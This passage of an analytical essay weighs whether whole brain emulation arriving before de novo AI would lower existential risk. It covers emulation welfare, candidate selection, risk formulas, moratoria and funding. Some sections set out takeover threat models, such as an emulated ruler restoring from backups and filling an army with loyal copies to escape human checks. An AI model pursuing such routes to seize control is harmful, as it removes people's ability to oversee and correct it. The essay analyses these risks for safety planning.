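An emulation of a single volunteer would have one advantage over Emma, because the volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan. But the volunteer could not know everything her copies would face, and a copy might change its mind. Asking the copy again wouldn't solve this, because testers would have to deceive it to learn how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. The copy's consent would also mean little if engineers had already adjusted it to agree.

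The earliest emulations might suffer most. Hanson expected models that got details wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. A Gizmodo article includes a warning that the first conscious machines could have severe mental deficits, be aware of them, and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

Employers might also hurt healthy emulations on purpose. Hanson doubts it, because employers in advanced industries today almost never use pain to motivate workers. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if they were hurt, and that Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used pain freely on slave labourers, who couldn't quit. An emulation couldn't quit either if its owner controlled its computer. Caplan adds that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

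Nobody can be sure that emulations would be conscious. Bradley and Saad argue that we can't reasonably put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would require a justification for her treatment. In the story, her copies experience about 10 billion years in the last stage of testing alone. Weighted by a 1% chance, that is equivalent to 100 million years, or more than a million human lifetimes.

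That much experience would take vastly more computing power than exists today. The world's AI chips could run 1,000 to 2,000 emulations, which even at five times human speed would together accumulate at most 10,000 years of experience per calendar year. Harm on Emma's scale would therefore require much cheaper computers, although the first few emulations could still suffer badly.

Bradley and Saad reject the argument that a company has to mistreat its emulations because a crueller rival would otherwise win the market. They answer that if every company reasons this way, the companies themselves create the race they use as an excuse. They also reject the idea that a company could make up for the harm by giving later copies pleasant lives, since that would do nothing for the copies it had already deleted.

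An estimate of the chance of usurpation leaves out the suffering of emulations. If people kept complete control over a billion emulations living in misery, the chance of usurpation would be zero, and an analyst who counted only human losses would call that world safe. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and assume that emulations are conscious when they are not. As Scientific American points out, if emulations replaced people and turned out not to be conscious, the experiences that make life worth living could disappear.

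Giving emulations the same rights as people could create problems. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, observe that current human norms may not always suit digital minds, even those that deserve moral consideration. For example, if every emulation had one vote, an emulated candidate with enough computers could win an election by copying herself.

### Would human motives make a takeover less dangerous?

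The main reason to think emulations less dangerous than de novo AI is that they would start with human motives and familiar human weaknesses. Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, an article for the Carboncopies Foundation, is almost certain that an emulation would not take over the world. He thinks a hostile one would lose interest long before it finished planning a takeover, because people rarely stay angry for more than a few days. He adds that copies of a person are no smarter than the original, that running them would be expensive, and that their power consumption would reveal them.

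The points about expense and power are good while each emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, but they offer little protection against a government or company that already owns the data centres. The argument about boredom fails if the plotter can save her state on her most determined day and start from it every morning. A hundred copies of someone who doesn't know nuclear physics don't know it either, but one copy could study it for years and then make a hundred copies of herself.

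Hanson hopes that ordinary people would become the retirees of the emulation economy, living on investments. Workers today don't rob and kill pensioners, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and financial system that they also rely on, and emulations might hold back for the same reason. Caplan doubts that this would last, because even a small risk in each generation of very fast emulations adds up quickly in human time. With a 0.5% chance per generation that emulations seize humanity's property, he gets around 40% per human year. That estimate depends on how fast the emulations run. At five times human speed, the same risk per generation would come to only about 0.1% a year. The estimate also assumes that the risk never changes, but a society that has respected property for 50 generations may be less likely to stop in the next.

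The history of dictatorship is the best evidence about people with unchecked power, and it isn't reassuring. Hitler and Stalin had human brains and, in many respects, ordinary human motives. Many rulers were limited by their dependence on other people, and eventually by their own deaths. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty for about a million prisoners.

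Human dictators die, and they depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An emulated dictator could escape both limits by restoring herself from a backup and filling the army with copies of someone who had already proved willing to fire. Being human is therefore much less of a safeguard in an emulation than in a person.

Emulations' human motives might still make a takeover less harmful. Even a cruel ruler usually wants some people to survive, if only to have subjects, whereas an AI with alien aims might have no use for anyone. But there is less reason to think that these motives would make an attempt less likely, since people have sought power over each other throughout history.

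### Whom to upload first

An emulation begins with the character of the person scanned, so choosing that person carefully might reduce several of these dangers. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) looked for guidance in how institutions chose people for earlier firsts. They assume that the first emulation would inevitably become superintelligent, but the choice would matter even if it didn't, because one early emulation could be copied many times.

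Feygin and colleagues recommend a competent researcher who dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, cares about other people's welfare and isn't much interested in power. Candidates would be volunteers between 21 and 65. They advise against a popular election and prefer something like NASA's astronaut programme, in which recruits trained for a year, with about 570 hours of classes. A long training period would let the selectors see what each candidate was like and give candidates time to withdraw.

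The Human Genome Project did not let staff donate their own DNA, in case they felt pressure to volunteer. One proposal would apply the same rule to emulation, barring everyone who works on a project, and their families, from being emulated. Genome donors could stay anonymous, but the first person emulated could not, and might become a target for people who oppose artificial life.

Such screening would probably exclude some dangerous candidates. But it couldn't show how the rest would behave as thousands of copies with power over everybody else, because nobody has been in that position. An ambitious candidate would also have good reason to seem modest for a year. Emulating several unrelated people at once would give some protection, since they could watch each other.

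Shulman also wanted developers to select and test early emulations for benevolence, so that any superorganisms that formed later would start with better values. But a careful committee might choose only the first few people to emulate. After that, employers would copy whoever did the most work for the least money, unless governments stopped them.

The first human emulation may not be a copy of any one person. Schons expects its developers to pool data from many brains, as Emma's makers did. Its character would then depend on how they combined and adjusted the data, and they would have to test its values much as developers test those of a trained AI.

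## Would emulation first lower the total risk, and should anyone try to bring it about?

If emulation came first, humanity would probably face two dangerous periods. One would begin when people could copy minds and run them in large numbers, and the other when somebody built AI more capable than those minds. If de novo AI came first, the danger from emulations might never arise, or might arise only after AI had changed everything else. Bostrom raised this objection in *Superintelligence*. Emulations could therefore make later AI safer and still increase the total risk.

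### When two transitions are safer than one

Let a be the chance that AI usurps human control if no emulations exist beforehand. Let e be the chance that emulations, or the people who own them, usurp control in the first transition. If humanity gets through that, let b be the chance that later AI usurps control. With emulation first, the total risk is

e + (1 − e) × b

This is lower than a only if

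b < (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

With a = 20% and e = 5%, b must be below about 15.8%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth to make up for the risk they add. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate the argument. The table gives the upper limit on b for other values of a and e.

| Risk from AI without emulations (a) | e = 2% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
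| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | Impossible |
| 20% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

If e is 5%, emulations must reduce the risk from AI by more than they add for it to be better that they come first. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of usurping control needs them to reduce that chance only a little, while someone who puts it at 10% needs them to halve it. Two people could therefore agree about what emulations would do and still disagree about whether they should come first, because one thinks AI is more likely to usurp control.

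The same formula applies to the earlier scenarios, where the risk from AI was 10% without emulations. Many fast, trusted emulations working for a careful leader cut that to 2%, so emulation first would be safer overall if the risk from emulations, e, were below about 8%. A few dozen slow, costly emulations cut it only to 9%, so e would have to be below about 1%. When several projects were racing, the risk from AI rose to 11%, so emulation first would not be safer at any value of e.

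b and e are linked because both depend on how many emulations there are. A few dozen could do little to stop a hostile AI, but they could hardly take over the world. Millions of cheap, fast ones might do both. An estimate that combines the help expected from a large population with the danger expected from a small one will understate the total risk of developing emulation first.

The formula also treats every usurpation as equally bad. If losing control to emulations were half as bad as losing it to AI, because human rulers would at least want some people to survive, the threshold in the first example would rise from 15.8% to 18.4%. The formula leaves out suffering among the emulations, which would count against emulation first.

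### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, rates emulation "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. In a short profile called *Whole brain emulation*, its researchers say they are reasonably confident that work on governing emulation could be important, but they aren't sure anyone should speed up the technology.

They see several points in favour of emulation. People have long experience of human minds, which might help them understand an emulation and prevent unintended behaviour. An emulation would probably start with human motives, though it might not keep them in a digital environment. Emulation should also come with more warning than other AI, because researchers will very likely emulate a worm before they emulate a person.

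However, 80,000 Hours points out that an emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, so hastening it could bring the danger sooner. The research might help people build brain-like AI, and a second transition would probably still follow. Digital people would not age or die, so their values might persist for a very long time, in the worst case under a permanent totalitarian government.

Emulation might still give little warning of a sudden jump in ability. In her 2014 reading group, Katja Grace suggested that the jump could be unusually abrupt because engineers would be "stealing" a finished technology instead of designing one. She compared this to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People might get steadily better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then gain a great deal at once. In the same discussion, Christiano guessed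 that emulation was especially likely to produce a big jump.

Both views could be right. Anyone could follow the progress from worms to mice, but emulated animals couldn't do people's jobs, so the economic effects might still arrive suddenly with the first human emulation. The early warning would help only if governments acted on the animal results. High running costs would make the change less sudden, since an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would replace very few workers.

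80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. Many people who worry about AI would accept the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because forecasters give emulation only about a 1% chance of coming first, and even under the medium AI forecast used earlier, the chance was only 11%.

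### What a push for emulation would do

People who want to hasten emulation hope it offers an alternative to what seem to be the only two ways to make AI safer: slowing AI down, or speeding up alignment research (the work of giving AI the right aims) relative to everything else. The introduction to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* describes uploading as a "third way", in which uploaded alignment researchers run faster. It compares this with OpenAI's Superalignment proposal to build an automated alignment scientist, except that people might have better reasons to trust an upload than a language model.

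But nobody can run researchers faster until an emulation works. Before then, the push is a large programme of brain research, which may well produce brain-like AI first. Let q be the chance that it does. Suppose that brain-like AI carries a 25% risk, and that if emulation arrives instead, e is 5% and b is 10%. The total risk with emulation first is then 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%, well below the 20% without a push. The risk from pushing is

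q × 25% + (1 − q) × 14.5%

| Chance that the push yields brain-like AI first (q) | Total risk with the push | Total risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 23% | 20% |
| 52% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 20% |

Emulation is the safer technology to have first in every row, but in the top row trying to get it first increases the risk. q seems high because developers of brain-like AI can stop earlier at every stage. Christiano thought emulation somewhat unlikely for a similar reason, and expected learning more about the brain to speed up AI instead.

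The 25% is as doubtful as q. Bostrom's reasons for thinking brain-like AI more dangerous than de novo AI have weakened now that de novo systems are also tangled and hard to inspect. If both carried a 20% risk, the push would lower the total risk for any q below 100%, provided it didn't make AGI arrive sooner. If brain-like AI carried a 40% risk, the push would lower the total risk only for q below about 22%.

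The calculation so far assumes that the push decides what comes first. It is much more likely that de novo AI will arrive first whatever brain researchers do. If the probability of that is 95%, the total risk is about 20.2% with q at 85% and 19.9% with q at 30%, so even a successful programme would barely change the total.

Because the push would change the total risk so little, even small side effects matter. Suppose it also brought de novo AI slightly closer, leaving safety researchers less time and raising the risk in those cases from 20% to 20.2%. Even with q at 30%, the total risk would then be just over 20%, so the push would have done slightly more harm than good.

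### Why emulation may need a halt in AI development

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations could reduce the risk from AI mainly if governments had stopped AI development. Without a halt, AGI would probably come first, and emulations would have to compete with it. The 20,000 chips that might run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. Even if future models needed over 100 chips each, the same chips could run nearly 200 copies. Employers would therefore choose an emulation only for work that required a human.

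The memo considers four qualities that might make an emulation worth that price: it would be a particular person, it would begin with human values, its mental limits would be familiar, and people might trust it for social or political reasons. The memo rejects the last two because engineers could more easily design an AI with predictable limits, and biological people with AI tools could serve on oversight bodies for much less money.

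One remaining possibility is to run many copies of trusted experts, but at present costs there would be too few of them. Another is to improve an emulated person step by step until she becomes a superintelligence with human values. That would work only if everyone else refrained from improving AI systems that were already better and easier to upgrade, which the author considers unlikely without a global moratorium.

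Researchers designing safer AI might also study an emulation to learn about human values. But they can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned a lot about human values from what people write. An emulation would add most if it showed what someone would come to believe after years of reflection, though that is also the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

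A moratorium would remove some of these problems by giving researchers time to develop emulation and keeping AI from increasing its lead. Emulations would still have to compete with existing AI systems, which would be cheaper, so they would need to offer something those systems couldn't, such as judgement that people had better reasons to trust.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo includes a simple model of whether it is worth funding emulation before AGI arrives. It assumes that AGI exists, governments have imposed a moratorium on further development, and emulation would be ready in month T with a funder's grant or Δ months later without it. The grant matters only if the moratorium collapses during those Δ months. If it collapses earlier, emulation is too late even with the grant, and if it lasts longer, emulation arrives in time without it.

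Suppose the moratorium has a constant rate h of collapsing each month. The chance that the grant makes the difference is

V = exp(−hT) × [1 − exp(−hΔ)] ≈ hΔ × exp(−hT)

The first factor is the chance that the moratorium lasts until month T, and the second is the chance that it then fails within the next Δ months.

The author estimates Δ as the time that all the field's work before AGI would save, multiplied by the grant's share of that work. If AGI is five years away, the field saves one month and a $100 million grant pays for about 30% of the work. If AGI is ten years away, the field saves two months, but the grant pays for only 15%. Both cases give 0.3 months, or about nine days.

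With T at 12 months, V is highest when the moratorium has an expected length of 12 months:

V = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

It falls to about 0.2% if the moratorium's expected length is three months, because the moratorium nearly always ends too soon. It is also about 0.2% if the expected length is ten years, because the moratorium nearly always lasts long enough without the grant. The author settles on 0.3%.

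The remaining inputs are guesses. The author puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10%, and the chance that politics would then permit a moratorium at another 10%. If both hold, getting emulations before the moratorium collapses reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, by ten percentage points. The author calls that last figure generous. The result is

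10% × 10% × 0.3% × 10% = 3 in a million.

| Grant | Time saved | Reduction in existential risk | Reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 in a million | 150 in a million |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 3 in a million | 30 in a million |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |

By these estimates, spending 100 times as much brings only about three times the benefit. The author thinks a $10 million grant might compare well with other ways of reducing existential risk, but that $1 billion would not.

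If the disaster would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by three in a million is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives, at about $4,200 each. The larger problem is that the model includes only benefits. The author deliberately leaves out any dangers from emulations and treats the effect on AI progress as negligible.

That effect may be larger than the benefit. The same memo estimates that $100 million for emulation would hasten AI by an average of 0.8 days. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by

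(0.8 ÷ 365) × 1% ≈ 22 in a million,

about seven times the benefit. The grant would do more good than harm only if a year of preparation were worth less than about 0.14 percentage points. Both estimates are too rough to settle the matter, and the grant may well not hasten AI at all. But anyone who takes the three in a million seriously can't ignore the 0.8 days.

T is especially doubtful, because the 12-month figure depends on help from AI that a strict moratorium would stop anyone from building. If governments stopped AI development earlier, emulation might need 20 more years of human-led work. The grant would then save more time, because no superintelligent AI would redo the work. If the grant saved a year and the moratorium had an expected length of 20 years, V would be about 1.8% and the benefit about 18 in a million. If the expected length were five years, V would fall back to about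 0.3%.

### When critics would support a crash project

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the research because AI developers could use its partial results before an emulation is finished. The paper says an emulated person would be powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but it considers the danger from AGI so great that running an emulation would probably be worth the risk.

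A crash project could still make sense if those partial results would do little extra harm. That might be because another group has already found the brain's important algorithms, or because the route to emulation is short and direct and yields few useful partial results. In the earlier calculation, these conditions lower q or reduce the harm from a leak.

The project would also need a realistic chance of finishing, since stopping halfway would leave only the fragments. The emulation would have to be close enough to a real person for people to trust it.

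The answer also depends on when AGI is expected. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and recognises that hardly anyone agrees. If so, leaks from brain research could lose a lot of valuable time. As a rough illustration, the author would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Someone who expects AGI in five years has less reason to worry about leaks, because there are fewer years to lose, but a crash project would have almost no chance of finishing in time.

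People disagree most sharply about what to do after a ban on AGI. One commenter on the post thinks funding emulation would then be safest, because people can tell whether it is progressing. Testers wouldn't need to be geniuses to compare an emulated mouse with real mice, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment research is succeeding. The commenter also prefers emulation to biologically enhancing human intelligence, because researchers would have to wait years before they could start testing the enhanced people.

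The post's author replied that emulation research *is* AGI research. A ban would be hard to sustain because people could keep discovering powerful algorithms using small computers and little equipment, and emulation researchers would be looking for such algorithms with official approval.

### Would a pause last long enough?

A pause helps emulation come first only if it lasts until the remaining work on emulation is done. If the pause's risk of collapse is constant over time, as in the memo's model, the chance that it lasts long enough is exp(−T ÷ L), where T is the time the remaining work takes and L is the pause's expected length.

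| Expected length of the pause | Emulation takes 1 year | Emulation takes 5 years | Emulation takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 5 years | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 78% | 37% |

The one-year column applies only if superintelligent AI does the research. In that case AGI would come before emulation, though emulation could still arrive before AI became more powerful. Without such help, the last column is the most realistic. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s. He thinks many of his readers will live to see one, but in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

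A company pausing training for several weeks to repair its safeguards would do almost nothing to help emulation come first, and neither would a modest agreement to develop AI more slowly. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is about six years away, while the late 2040s are more than 20 years away. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to slow to little more than a quarter of its expected speed for two decades while brain research continued at full speed. Only a lasting international ban could plausibly slow AI that much, and no such ban was in force in October 2026.

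The commenter who defended connectomics on the net-harm post doubts there will ever be one, because it would have to cover basic research worldwide. The commenter says that anyone may still legally do basic research that could make uranium enrichment cheap or let people create plagues in a garage, and calls a past US attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm useless and unconstitutional.

In 2001 the US government classified a laser enrichment method that an Australian company, Silex, had developed privately, so governments do sometimes restrict dangerous research at an early stage. But this is limited evidence that they could restrict AI research, because enrichment eventually requires a factory, while someone can test an idea about learning algorithms on an ordinary computer.

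Emulation might account for little of the benefit of even a successful 20-year ban, because biological researchers could also spend those 20 years working on alignment without it. Emulations would help only if alignment were still unsolved when they arrived, and if faster or more numerous researchers could then solve it.

### What a funder could do now

The field is too small to spend a very large grant quickly. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, and the memo's author puts annual funding for it in the low tens of millions of dollars. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times that, but laboratories would need years to hire and train people. The author expects the money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

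Choosing the right project is also hard. Hardly anyone works on the brain's learning rules. That work would be the most valuable, but it would also help developers of brain-like AI. A complete mouse connectome seems safer, but it might lack the molecular information that an emulation needs.

If the memo is right that AI would redo most early work, a funder would lose little by waiting. It could pay a small team to plan an emulation programme, including its security, and commit billions only if a moratorium began. By the memo's estimates, holding back $100 million would delay emulation by about nine days, and holding back $1 billion would delay it by about 15 days. Money spent during a moratorium would also speed up emulation more directly, because more microscopes and robots would shorten the final scan. Waiting makes less sense if the moratorium began before AGI, since early work would then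 keep more of its value.

The net-harm post urges caution about funding any research that is supposed to help safety more than it hastens AI, because grantmakers have misjudged such projects before. It compares this to shopping at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere, but a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

The commenter who defended connectomics thinks this goes too far. The commenter says funders should give heavy weight to any risk of hastening AGI, but should not treat it as automatically disqualifying, and should judge each project on its details. The commenter hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. Such a map could help alignment research only if AGI came late or a pause held, but researchers would have to start developing the methods now to have it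 by then.

Research on strategy and governance avoids most of this dispute, because it produces no brain data that an AI developer could use. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be extremely valuable to work out whether anyone should pursue emulation, and knew of nobody working on that question full-time. Three researchers at $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, less than 1% of a $100 million grant. They could also draft rules on who may copy, own or delete an emulation. Governments might need those rules at short notice if AGI arrived first and soon built an emulation.
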